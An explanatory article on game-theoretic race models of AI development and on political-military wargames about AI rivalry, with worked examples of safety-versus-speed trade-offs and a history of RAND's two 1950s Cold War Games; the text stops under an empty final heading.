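# Political-military wargames and formal models of the AI race

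## What race models and political-military games are

An AI race is a competition in which companies or states try to build very powerful AI before their rivals do, and each may give up some safety to gain speed. Researchers study such races mainly through race models and political-military games. Race models are mathematical models in which competitors weigh safety against speed as they try to reach a prize first. In political-military games, people play governments or other organisations in a crisis or rivalry, and referees decide what follows from their moves. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, pioneered such games in the United States in the 1950s.

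AI laboratories already compete openly, and their conduct provides some evidence about AI races. But nobody has seen the end of a race to decisive AI, meaning AI that would give its owner a lasting advantage over everyone else. Such a race may not even have an end. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) called the case for a definitive endpoint speculative and thought that companies might instead race indefinitely, each trying to stay ahead. They added that being first may bring little advantage, since latecomers can free-ride on the leader's research. Claims about the decisive stage therefore rest on deductions from assumptions or on decisions people made in simulations.

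### The race as a mathematical model

Game theory is the mathematics of situations in which one party's best choice depends on what the others choose. To build a game-theoretic model, the modeller lists the players and their options, then assigns each player a payoff for every combination of choices, which is a number for how good that combination is for that player. The modeller then looks for an equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

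Suppose two firms are each about to release an AI system. Each can test its system for some months or rush it out. The payoffs below are made up for illustration, and firm A's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | Firm B tests | Firm B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A tests** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Firm A rushes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B tests, A earns 4 by rushing and 3 by testing. If B rushes, A earns 1 by rushing and 0 by testing. A earns more by rushing either way, and the same holds for B, so both rush and earn 1 each, though each would earn 3 if both tested. Game theorists call this pattern the prisoner's dilemma.

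Small changes to the payoffs change the result. If customers shun a firm that rushes alone, so that it earns 2 rather than 4, each firm does best by copying the other. Both testing and both rushing are then equilibria, and the game is called a stag hunt. If a firm that rushes alone still earns 4, but two untested releases together cause a disaster that costs each firm 5, each firm wants to rush only if the other holds back. This is the game of chicken. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for language models, matches capability races to the prisoner's dilemma, the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt, and brinkmanship to chicken. Nobody has measured the real payoffs, yet a modeller's choice among these three games determines much of the conclusion.

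Published models also differ in the payoffs they assume. In the two-company race in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), each company earns 2.0 in a round if both choose "Unsafe" development, but only 1.0 if both choose "Safe". At the end of the race, however, a company that has taken risks may lose everything it has earned. Leaving aside the prize for winning, two companies that always chose "Unsafe" would do worse than two that always chose "Safe" if the chance of losing everything were above 50 percent.

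Real firms can also change pace as they watch each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose a speed of development at every moment, from a full pause to a flat-out race, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If that risk is low, racing is an equilibrium but permanent joint restraint is not; if it is high, the reverse is true; and in between, both are equilibria.

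### One turn of a political-military game

*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes a game that shows how a turn works. Four of the eight players take the roles of the presidents and defence chiefs of the United States and China. The other four play the chief executives and AI laboratory heads of Alphabet, which owns Google, and Tencent, a Chinese technology company.

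A game opens with a scenario, which describes the world at the start of play. Bloomfield's *Political Gaming* (1959), an account of early exercises at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere, reported that organisers often wrote the scenario as a series of invented press releases, beginning two days before the crisis. Bloomfield also wanted each team, before the first move, to write down its goals and how it expected events to unfold, because otherwise nobody could check afterwards what the team had assumed.

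The teams then deliberate. For example, the American president might want an agreement with China to slow AI development, while the defence secretary doubts that China would keep it. They argue it out, then talk to the other teams. They might offer China mutual inspections and ask Alphabet's players, who need not tell the truth, how far along their laboratory is.

Next, each team commits to its moves, some in public and some in secret. The Americans might openly propose a treaty and secretly order the theft of Tencent's research. The game was later named Intelligence Rising. Its first tabletop version allowed each team two policy moves a turn, according to *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024). Teams committed without knowing what the others had chosen, and the referee resolved all the moves at once.

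The next step is adjudication, in which a referee, a rule or dice determine the outcome of a move. In the 2019 game, each organisation has a limited stock of "talent" to assign to research and rolls one die for each unit assigned. No such rule covers the theft, so the referee has to judge whether American spies could have broken in, sometimes with the help of a random number, and tells only the American team the outcome. Larger exercises divide this work among several people. RAND used one team of umpires to rule on whether written moves were plausible before they took effect, and a separate "nature" team to invent crises elsewhere in the world when play slowed.

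At the end of each turn, the referee describes the new state of the world, and the teams continue from there. In one MIT game, the staff produced a newspaper each night with the events that the players would face the next morning. The early AI games ran for four to eight turns, each covering a year or two.

After the last turn, the players and referee hold a discussion. The referee reveals whatever was still hidden, and the players say which rulings they disagreed with. Bloomfield reported that nearly every participant thought this discussion was perhaps the most valuable part of the exercise, but he advised against holding it immediately because players needed time to come out of their roles. The game produces a story and the reasons for what happened in it. In one of the early AI games, the story ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1 percent and newspaper sources disagreeing about whether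 a newly built general AI was safe.

### Kinds of game and their purposes

Games differ in how much their rules constrain the players. In free play, participants may propose any action that their role could plausibly take. At the other extreme, nineteenth-century war games used elaborate rule books to determine outcomes. Intelligence Rising falls between the two, since players choose their policies freely but advance their research along a set path. Free play relies heavily on the referee's assumptions about how the world works, while a rule book builds the designer's assumptions into every game played with it.

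Games also differ in length. Gruetzemacher and colleagues separate three formats. In a decision game, which takes an hour or two, players answer questions about a prompt and explain their answers, often without adjudication. A tabletop exercise usually lasts a few hours. Participants play by discussing a scenario, and one referee can often run it alone. A full-scale game can last more than a week and take a year or longer to prepare, with note-takers and a "white cell" of people who adjudicate. Practitioners use these terms differently. *How Can the Coast Guard Use Gaming?* (Tingstad, Wong and Savitz, 2020) treats tabletop exercises as distinct from wargames, though they share some elements.

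A political-military game also differs from a wargame in the older, battlefield sense. Bloomfield wrote that material factors such as forces and territory generally decide the outcome of a battlefield game, and that the organisers can name a victor. Political games depend on human judgement, and victory in them "is not a very meaningful concept".

In 2020, the game designer Elizabeth Bartels distinguished four purposes for games that inform policy, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise her work. The examples from an AI race are only illustrations.

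- **Exploring a system.** Experts play in order to bring out how they think a problem works and how it may develop, for instance how chip supplies, laboratories and governments affect one another.
- **Comparing conditions.** Organisers vary the circumstances and watch how decisions change. They might play the same crisis with and without a means of verifying a pause.
- **Finding new options.** Players look for courses of action that break with present policy, such as something other than racing or stopping.
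- **Evaluating actions.** Organisers judge what players did against a standard laid down beforehand, for example whether a government following its emergency plan kept control of a stolen model.

A game built for one of these purposes can provide poor evidence when used for another. If players are free to invent anything, two sessions will differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot show the effect of changing one condition. Brewer (1974), in *Gaming*, argued that a game should be judged by its purpose and complained that people rarely did so in practice. Intelligence Rising is mainly a teaching game, although its facilitators also use it to explore possible futures.

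### Four meanings of "reliable"

In *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, Rubel (2006) found no accepted criteria for telling a sound war game from a fatally flawed one, and thought organisational politics too often decided the verdict. Part of the difficulty is that calling a game "reliable" can mean four things: its conclusion follows from its assumptions, its result repeats, it predicts what real parties will do, or it reveals a possibility nobody had listed.

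Anyone with the training can check whether a race model's conclusions follow from its assumptions by working through the proof. Fudenberg and Koh's results hold for any two firms that fit the model's assumptions, but the proof doesn't establish whether Anthropic and OpenAI fit them. A game has no proof to check, because its outcome depends on the judgement of players and referees. Readers can instead check whether the rules, the scenario or the referee made an outcome likely before anyone played. For example, a scenario that gives one side a month's lead and no way to talk to its rival will often produce a race. The three facilitators of the game Intelligence Rising also helped design it, and they acknowledge that they push its stories in particular directions, partly without meaning to.

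A game is repeatable if it gives similar results with different players or referees. Solving a formal model again gives the same result, but that result may include more than one outcome. Fudenberg and Koh's model, for example, allows both racing and restraint when risk is in the middle range. Bloomfield suggested testing the repeatability of games by running several at once on the same problem and comparing the outcomes. The comparison is most informative when the referees don't know one another. Intelligence Rising's facilitators regularly exchanged lessons, and they acknowledge that their reflections are therefore not independent.

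Predictive accuracy is how often a method's forecasts match what the real parties later decide. Measuring it requires counting misses as well as hits. Bloomfield recalled that MIT students playing a game in 1958 anticipated the coming rebellion of French settlers and soldiers in Algeria. That is one striking hit without a count of misses, and Bloomfield himself remained unsure that games could forecast. The Hoover Institution, which is building a wargame archive, says that wargames do not predict what will happen in a conflict, and values them for showing how and why an outcome came about.

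Race models need the same test, and a laboratory experiment can provide a weak version of it. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up volunteers and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development moved a player forward faster but raised that player's own risk of a setback. The researchers expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, but found no significant difference between a maximum of 60 percent and one of 90 percent. In an exploratory analysis of 338 participants, the most robust predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. Volunteers playing for small stakes are in a very different position from the head of an AI company, so the experiment is better evidence of how people handle this kind of problem than of what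 any AI company will do.

**Does it reveal anything new?** The economist Thomas Schelling observed that nobody, however imaginative, can list the things that would never occur to them. A modeller has to write down the options before solving the model, so the players in it can never choose one the modeller missed. The consequences of those options can still be surprising. Fudenberg and Koh found that racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI development possibly can, which few people would have guessed. In a game with free play, a player can also be surprised by an option itself, because someone else is thinking about how to beat them. The Algerian episode is better evidence of this than of whether games can predict events, since the umpires had doubted that the students' move was plausible.

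Other work is needed to show that a possibility found in this way matters. Such a possibility can also help correct a model. Bartels (2017), in *Adding Shots on Target*, an essay for War on the Rocks, described a RAND team that had drafted a game-theoretic model of conflict in space. Before paying for a program that could work through thousands of cases, the team played a short manual game to check whether the model correctly described the decisions open to each side.

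## What formal models of the AI race derive

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models how much safety competing teams would give up if each considered only its own payoff. Several later models extend this one or change one of its assumptions, and some of the changes reverse its conclusions.

### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

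In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, represents its skill and resources and is a random value between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winning team's safety level.

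A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is enmity, meaning how much worse a team finds a rival's safe victory than its own. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster, so no team in the model prefers a disaster to a rival's victory.

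The maximum capability, µ, determines how much a team can improve its chance of winning by cutting corners. A team that drops every precaution adds 1 point to its score. If µ is 10, the gap between two teams will usually be larger than that, so recklessness will seldom change the winner. If µ is close to 0, the teams are nearly equal in capability, so recklessness decides the race and, in equilibrium, no team takes any precautions.

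### A worked example with two teams

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by D. The leader has chosen safety level s, and the follower has two options.

- **Concede.** The leader wins and its AI works with probability s. A rival's success is worth 1 − e to the follower, so conceding is worth (1 − e)s.
- **Undercut.** To overtake, the follower has to set its own safety level just below s − D. It then wins, and its payoff is about s − D.

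The follower has no reason to undercut as long as (1 − e)s is at least s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The leader can therefore keep a safety level of D/e and still win, or take full precautions if D is larger than e. Armstrong and colleagues state the same result, though they don't write out the follower's two payoffs.

If the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, the follower would undercut a leader that chose a safety level of 0.8, because it would get about 0.5 by undercutting and 0.4 by conceding. At a safety level of 0.6, both options are worth 0.3 to the follower and the leader is secure. The chance of disaster is then 40 percent. If enmity rises to 1, conceding is worth nothing to the follower, and the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.3, which raises the chance of disaster to 70 percent. If enmity is 0.3 or lower, the leader takes full precautions.

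The follower also cuts corners on safety, although it loses. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, solved a more general model that includes this one as a special case. In their solution, the follower's safety level is 1 − e times the leader's, where e is the enmity. In the example with an enmity of 0.5, the follower's safety level is 0.3, half the leader's. This makes their scores equal, so the leader would lose if it were any more careful.

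None of these percentages estimates a real danger. The model puts capability and safety on one scale, so each unit of precaution reduces progress by exactly one unit, and nobody has measured either quantity for an AI laboratory.

### Why knowing more can be more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for three cases, in which teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and µ is 2.

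| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Teams that know nothing all choose the same safety level, s, so each of the n teams has a 1-in-n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety level by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s times e, so the team gains εse/µ. It also loses ε/n, because its AI is now more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en). For the two-team case in the table, this means full safety.

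A team that knows only its own capability takes more precautions if it is strong, because it expects to win, and fewer if it is weak. The race is then dangerous when the winner is weak, which happens only if every team is weak. When capabilities are public, the race is dangerous whenever the top two teams are close, even if both are strong. As µ grows, the chance that all n teams are weak shrinks in proportion to 1/µⁿ, but the chance of a close finish shrinks only in proportion to 1/µ.

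The teams themselves lose from the extra knowledge. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which restates the model, gives a formula for a team's expected utility before it learns its place in the race. For two teams with an enmity of 1, this is half the winner's average safety level. In the table's example, it is 0.50 with no information and about 0.29 with full information.

Ignorance is always the safest condition in this model, but which of the other two is safer can vary. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67 percent when capabilities are public and 78 percent when each team knows only its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research in 2013 was close to complete ignorance, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Companies now publish test scores with each new model, which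 brings them closer to the public condition.

Adding teams raises the danger when capabilities are public or completely unknown. When each team knows only its own capability, more teams can make the race safer if capability matters enough. With an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 percent to 1.3 percent, because the most capable of five teams is rarely weak. Armstrong and colleagues still recommended encouraging teams to merge, since splitting them up would help only in very specific situations.

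### Adding luck

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues replaced this rule with a probability. In their two-state model, a state whose score is higher by L wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−mL)). They call m the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 62 percent chance of winning when m is 5 and a chance above 99 percent when m is 50.

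Luck makes states more careful, because giving up safety does less to improve their chances of winning. Luck can also reverse the finding about information. In one case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted, with enmity at 0.9, public capabilities are more dangerous than private ones when m is above about 6, and safer when m is lower. A state that is only slightly behind gains little by cutting corners if luck will probably settle the race anyway. A state that can see it is far behind has little reason to compete, but if capabilities are private, weak states keep taking risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues concluded that openness helps early in a technology's development, when progress is uncertain, and that secrecy is safer near the end.

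The paper illustrates its model with four historical cases. One is the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev boasted of his country's missile production, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. The case fits the idea that a state that wrongly believes it is behind will take risks. But the danger in the missile race was a build-up of weapons, not the accident with a new technology that the model describes. Because there is one case for each combination of openness and distance between the rivals, the examples show how to apply the model but do little to test it.

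Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's carelessness contribute to a disaster, as it would if both sides ran dangerous tests before the race ended. Each state then bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit, and overall risk rises in all three information conditions.

### Adding time

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) changes the model by letting two states wait before deploying the technology. Each state's knowledge can rise through three levels. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version available to it, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A more powerful version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster. A state that reaches the third level can deploy safely.

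In this model, a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. If enmity is high and the follower's technology is good enough to give it a real chance of winning, the follower deploys that technology before understanding it. If the follower catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, so the risk falls. If enmity is only moderate or the follower is too weak to win, the follower waits, and a gap is safer than a tie. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a larger lead always allows the leader to be safer, because no one in that model can gain anything by waiting.

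The two models can therefore suggest opposite policies. Under the 2013 model, outsiders should welcome a wide lead. Stafford and colleagues think the world might sometimes be safer if other countries helped the follower catch up, though they warn that reducing enmity may work better. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the reward for winning is high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between leader and follower is neither too small nor too large.

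*Safety Not Guaranteed* also describes how safety research can make a disaster more likely. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, a state risks causing a disaster each time it deploys its most powerful version. If the chance of disaster is below about 17 percent, both states always deploy their most powerful version. If it is just above 17 percent, the follower considers this too dangerous and waits. Research that lowers the chance from slightly above 17 percent to slightly below it therefore increases the overall risk of disaster. Larger improvements can still reduce the risk. Where the model had several equilibria, Stafford and colleagues reported the safest one, so their results describe a best case.

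In all three models, more enmity never makes a race safer. This shared result is weaker evidence than it looks, because enmity is the only reason anyone in the models has to neglect safety.

### Developers who copy success

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) drops the assumption that developers calculate their best choice. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which members of a population tend to copy whoever has earned more, to compute which behaviour becomes common. The three possible strategies are to always act safely, to always act unsafely, and to start safe and then copy the rival's previous move.

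A race has a fixed number of steps. Each step earns a little income, and the final one earns a large prize. An unsafe developer moves v times as fast as a safe one but has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its earnings. When the prize is close enough to outweigh the income from each step, simple arithmetic gives two thresholds, with the whole prize counted as 1.

- Two safe developers share the prize and get 1/2 each. Two unsafe ones also share it but finish v times sooner, so each gets v(1 − p)/2 for the same amount of time. Universal safety pays better if p is above 1 − 1/v.
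- Safe behaviour spreads if it pays better on average against a population that is half safe and half unsafe. A safe developer gets 1/2 against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets v(1 − p) against a safe rival and half of that against an unsafe one. Safety wins this comparison only if p is above 1 − 1/(3v).

If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, the risk thresholds are 33 percent and 78 percent. Between these thresholds, unsafe behaviour takes over even though everyone would do better if all were safe. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone and argue that regulation is useful only there. Below 33 percent, they say, rules would hold back useful innovation, and above 78 percent developers become safe without regulation. With more teams, the dilemma zone expands until no level of risk makes developers safe on their own, because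 a larger group is more likely to include at least one reckless team.

The prize matters less in a long race. In the examples Han and colleagues give, the prize is worth 10,000 and each step earns 4. The prize averages 100 a step over 100 steps and dominates every decision, but over a million steps it averages only 0.01, and developers care more about their regular income. Safe strategies then usually win, and Han and colleagues found conditions in which encouraging more risk would raise welfare, which they define as the developers' average payoff. Because this definition leaves out harm to everyone else, their case against regulating low-risk races is much weaker if a setback can hurt bystanders.

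Fernández Domingos and Han have since compared a model of this kind with the choices of their volunteers. They added a strategy that the 2019 model lacked, which starts unsafe and then matches the rival. At their standard settings, the most common strategy changed sharply with the level of risk. The model fitted the volunteers' choices best when the researchers made copying much noisier and less sensitive to earnings. It then reproduced the broad pattern, including the small difference between the two higher levels of risk. The researchers chose those settings after seeing the data, so the fit shows that a model of this kind can describe such behaviour, but not that it would have predicted it.

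### Models from 2025 and 2026

*Racing to the Precipice* assumed that the prospect of a shared catastrophe restrains competitors, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that it does not, because the harm from a catastrophe cancels out of the calculation. In a simplified case, a catastrophe is equally likely whoever deploys first. A state that expects its rival to deploy anyway then faces the same expected harm whether it moves first or second. However large that harm is, it does not affect the state's choice, which depends only on the advantage of being first.

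In *Racing to the Precipice*, the cost of a disaster affects a team's choice because that choice changes the probability of disaster. The cost also matters in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two states that either race towards superintelligence or pause. Its four main variables are the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, the capability gap, the winner's advantage and uncertainty about the technology, and it concludes that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. Fear of disaster restrains a government in these models only if its own restraint makes the disaster less likely.

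*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the view that the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can do most intellectual work, is a prisoner's dilemma. It objects to the assumed payoffs, arguing that people may overestimate what the winner would gain. It also argues that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. A prisoner's dilemma played once cannot represent this effect, because both players choose at the same moment and neither can influence the other.

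Firms can sustain restraint in some models where they respond to each other over time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), written after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier" in September 2026, models two firms that continuously adjust their speed. Restraint becomes easier to sustain if safety research moves faster or if firms care more about the future. It becomes harder if capabilities are hidden, presumably because a firm can't respond to a burst of speed that it can't see. Secrecy is therefore harmful in this model, whereas ignorance was the safest condition in the 2013 model.

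*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* divides the pressure to race into impatience, the harm that a firm's risks do to others, and the contest for the prize, and estimates the size of each for a period of rapid AI progress. It also describes an earlier model, published in 2026 by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, in which splitting an industry among more firms moves a fixed pool of resources towards speed. This agrees with what Armstrong and colleagues found for most cases.

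### What the models assume

The table compares the main versions of five of the models on six points that matter in real rivalries. Other models do include attack or sabotage.

| Assumption | Armstrong and colleagues | Han and colleagues | Stafford and colleagues | Emery-Xu and colleagues | Fudenberg and Koh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unitary actors** | Each team decides as one | Each developer decides as one | Each state decides as one | Each state decides as one | Each firm decides as one |
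| **Fixed players** | Yes, any number of teams | Yes within a race, though strategies spread between races | Yes, two states | Yes, two states with fixed budgets | Yes, two firms |
| **Known payoffs** | Yes, though capabilities may be hidden | Set by the modellers; developers copy whoever earns more | Yes | Yes, though capabilities may be hidden | Yes |
| **No attack** | None | None | None on a rival's programme, but deploying a weapon can end the race | None | None |
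| **No secret breach of agreements** | No agreements | No agreements, but others may discover unsafe work | No agreements | No agreements | Restraint without a formal agreement |
| **No elections** | None | None | None | None; the type of government can affect how bad a disaster seems | None |

As the row on unitary actors shows, these models treat a president who wants a pause and a defence secretary who doesn't trust the other side as one player with one set of payoffs, which leaves out a good deal of politics. The row on agreements matters just as much for policy, because a government deciding whether to sign a treaty has to consider whether the other side would cheat and whether anyone would notice.

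The modellers know that they have left these things out. Armstrong and colleagues listed possible refinements, such as varying the enmity between teams, but thought that "the simple model is enough to gain useful insights". Stafford and colleagues fixed the rate of progress and ignored the cost of effort to concentrate on decisions to deploy. Han and colleagues argued that researchers need models because they have so little data on the race. A modeller can hold everything else fixed to find out what one mechanism does, such as how a rival close behind changes a leader's precautions, which is seldom possible in real cases or games with many players. This supports using models to understand the race, but how well game theorists forecast real decisions is a separate question.

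Writing an assumption down also lets critics change it and see how the results change. Armstrong and colleagues stated their rule for choosing the winner, so Emery-Xu and colleagues could replace it and find that the danger of openness depended on it. Han and colleagues likewise state their payoffs, in which a safe developer gets none of the prize even when its unsafe rival suffers a setback. If the safe developer got the prize in that case, the threshold above which safety spreads would fall from 78 percent to about 54 percent in the example where unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, and the dilemma zone would shrink by about half.

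Arithmetic alone can reveal such a dependence, but deciding which version is right requires evidence about the world. In the case of luck, that would mean knowing how decisive the AI race is, which Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge is difficult to quantify.

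## The two Cold War Games at RAND, 1954–1956

In the mid-1950s, two divisions of RAND each built a game about the US-Soviet rivalry and named it the Cold War Game, or COW. The Mathematical Analytics Division reduced the rivalry to quantities and fixed rules, and its players started a nuclear war more than once. The Social Sciences Division thought this design ridiculous and replied with a role-playing game, in which nobody used a nuclear weapon. Emery (2021), in *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, used RAND's archives to compare the two games and concluded that the realism of the second made its players careful. Whether the two games can serve as a test of formal methods against free play depends on the details of each design.

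Robert Specht, a RAND mathematician, said at the time that designers faced a dilemma, because a realistic game soon becomes too complicated to repeat and a game simple enough to repeat leaves out much of the world. Alexander Mood, who helped to build the mathematicians' game, favoured fixed rules because he wanted to test war plans scientifically. The social scientists chose realism. *A fiction of long standing*, a study of political gaming and another RAND forecasting technique, argues that Cold War social scientists held quite different views on whether they could copy the methods of the natural sciences, although historians sometimes portray them as confident that they could.

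### The mathematicians' game

Mood, Olaf Helmer and J. O'Connell guided the design, and the division ran the game in RAND's systems research laboratory. They hoped to turn it into a way to test real cold-war strategies. One player would follow a fixed American strategy, the others would react as foreign countries would, and the outcome would predict the consequences of that strategy. But in May 1954, Helmer acknowledged that "our ability to predict in the political sciences in general was not very good".

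The players managed nineteen countries between them. Each player represented a "power focus", which could gain control of countries during play. The designers had first thought of giving each player a country. Every country had a simple economy with five commodities. Players traded, allocated resources and built up military forces. They could form alliances, or use underground organisations to start strikes, sabotage a rival's military effort and overthrow governments. The military rules covered foreign bases, peacetime deployments, and conventional and atomic war.

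Players recorded their decisions with pegs and chips on boards that their rivals could see, so they knew much that governments in a real crisis have to guess. The laboratory's staff objected to the pegs and chips because they feared that players would concentrate on handling them and neglect long-range strategy. They also objected to the open boards, which they feared made the exercise "just a game" and prevented referees from controlling who knew what.

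The rules also fixed the damage from an attack with hydrogen bombs.

| Level of damage | Capital lost | Population lost | Military forces lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Level 1:** nobody has hit the attacker earlier that year, and nobody hit the target the year before | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| **Level 2:** otherwise | 30% | 15% | 15% |
| **Level 3:** "all cases" | 60% | 40% | 30% |

The table doesn't show when the third level replaced the other two. After any attack, a quarter of the target's effective population had to go into emergency service the next year. If several attacks hit a country in the same year, only the largest loss counted.

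Under the first two levels, striking first was an advantage. If the United States attacked and the Soviet Union replied in the same year, the Soviet Union lost 50 percent of its capital and 30 percent of its population, while the United States lost 30 percent and 15 percent. The victim could strike back at full strength by waiting until the next year, but only if nobody attacked it again before then. Because losses within a year were not cumulative, no country could lose more than 60 percent of its capital or 40 percent of its population in one year.

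Helmer wanted political experts to help set up the model and supply data for it, but not to use their intuition once play began. A participant, he said, "acts as something like an analogue computer", a machine that solves a problem by imitating it physically. The participant would respond to stimuli from the game with strategic decisions. The social scientists thought the mathematicians had only hidden human judgement in the numbers. Somebody had to decide, for example, that a country would lose 30 percent of its population in a hydrogen bomb attack, rather than 10 percent or 70.

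According to the minutes of a RAND committee meeting in May 1954, one early round opened with American and Soviet hydrogen bombings. The third player, who represented an artificial Middle East, then occupied both countries. The final round began in the present, covered about two years and ended when atomic war broke out. Emery describes only these two rounds and doesn't say how many were played, so we can't tell from his account how often the game ended in nuclear war.

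The only political scientist among the players complained that the game had no room for "any real political action". Helmer admitted that this criticism would be devastating if justified, but answered that players had struggled for power throughout, with threats, bribes, alliances and subversion. He also wrote that the designers had neither sought nor claimed realism, at least in detail. This is hard to reconcile with his hope of predicting the consequences of a strategy, which by his own account required players to imitate other countries' reactions as closely as possible. The designers learned from the game but got no definitive scientific results, and RAND went on to develop games that relied more on computers.

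### The social scientists' game

Hans Speier, Herbert Goldhamer, Joseph Goldsen and Victor Hunt created the second game. Its players acted as the executive branches of the United States, the Soviet Union and Western European countries such as France and West Germany. Goldhamer and Speier noted in *Some Observations on Political Gaming* (1959) that every player had spent time in the country he or she represented and was familiar with many members of its ruling groups.

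RAND's experimenters soon gave up assigning numbers to political and economic factors. Bloomfield reported that they concluded doing so would oversimplify the world and confuse their assessment of strategies. They chose free play instead. Under their written rules, a move went through five steps.

1. The player told the referee roughly what the government intended to do and on what date. The referee then decided who would move next.
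2. The player submitted the move in writing and specified who should and shouldn't learn of it. The referee could also demand the reasons for the move and its expected consequences.
3. The referee ruled on whether the move was feasible. Governments could do only what their executives were legally free to do, and could not use weapons they didn't have. The player could argue against the ruling, but otherwise had to change the move or pass.
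4. The referee decided what the other teams would find out, which might be the whole move, part of it or something false.
5. The other teams responded or passed.

Goldhamer devised a "Nature" team, which moved alongside the governments and introduced events such as famines, popular disturbances, new technology and the deaths of important people. He thought that without this team, governments would have started every event in the game. The referee could also take everyone back to an earlier point and try a different move, which made it possible to examine the effect of one decision with the same players and history.

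Most teams had to act as they believed their governments would. Only the American team could follow whatever strategy it thought best, without special regard for domestic politics, because the designers wanted to try a wide range of American strategies.

The division played four rounds between February 1955 and April 1956. The first two lasted only a few days and served mainly to work out the design. The third took four weeks in the summer of 1955, and a dozen RAND staff spent about half their time on it. Thirteen people worked almost full-time for a month on the fourth, in April 1956. Three of them were senior State Department officials. Jeffrey Kitchen joined the American team, Edward Page joined the Soviet team, and Albert Franklin, a dean at the department's Foreign Service Institute, was one of the referees. Real-world news had kept interfering with the early rounds, so the designers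 set later ones slightly in the future.

In the fourth round, the Soviet team kept modernising its forces but adopted a "peaceful" foreign policy that relied on economic, cultural and political pressure. This divided NATO. The American and European players began to question the whole plan for fighting a war in Europe. The European governments were unwilling to spend heavily on defence until convinced that the weapons and tactics made sense, and the players became more aware of how many people an atomic war in Europe would kill.

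The French team added to the strain because French governments kept changing, and their commitments changed with them. This frustrated the American players much as the real France frustrated Washington. The allies then discussed how to revive the alliance, and their talks produced an analysis of the conditions under which the United States might offer to share nuclear weapons and the Europeans might accept. Goldsen rated this analysis among the round's most useful products. No team used a nuclear weapon in any of the four rounds.

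Goldhamer and Speier discussed three uses for the method: educating people, testing a strategy before it was tried in the real world, and showing where more research was needed. The analysis of nuclear sharing is a good example of the third. The educational use helped the format spread to MIT and the State Department. Testing strategies was the most ambitious use, and in 1954 Goldhamer had written that he was not trying to develop a quick and effective test of cold-war strategies. He expected the benefits to come from discussion, because players who had to defend their intuitive decisions would have to spell out their political assumptions. The 1959 paper lists several variants of the game that a thorough study would need to try, which suggests that the game's designers still regarded the method as experimental.

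### Emery's explanation

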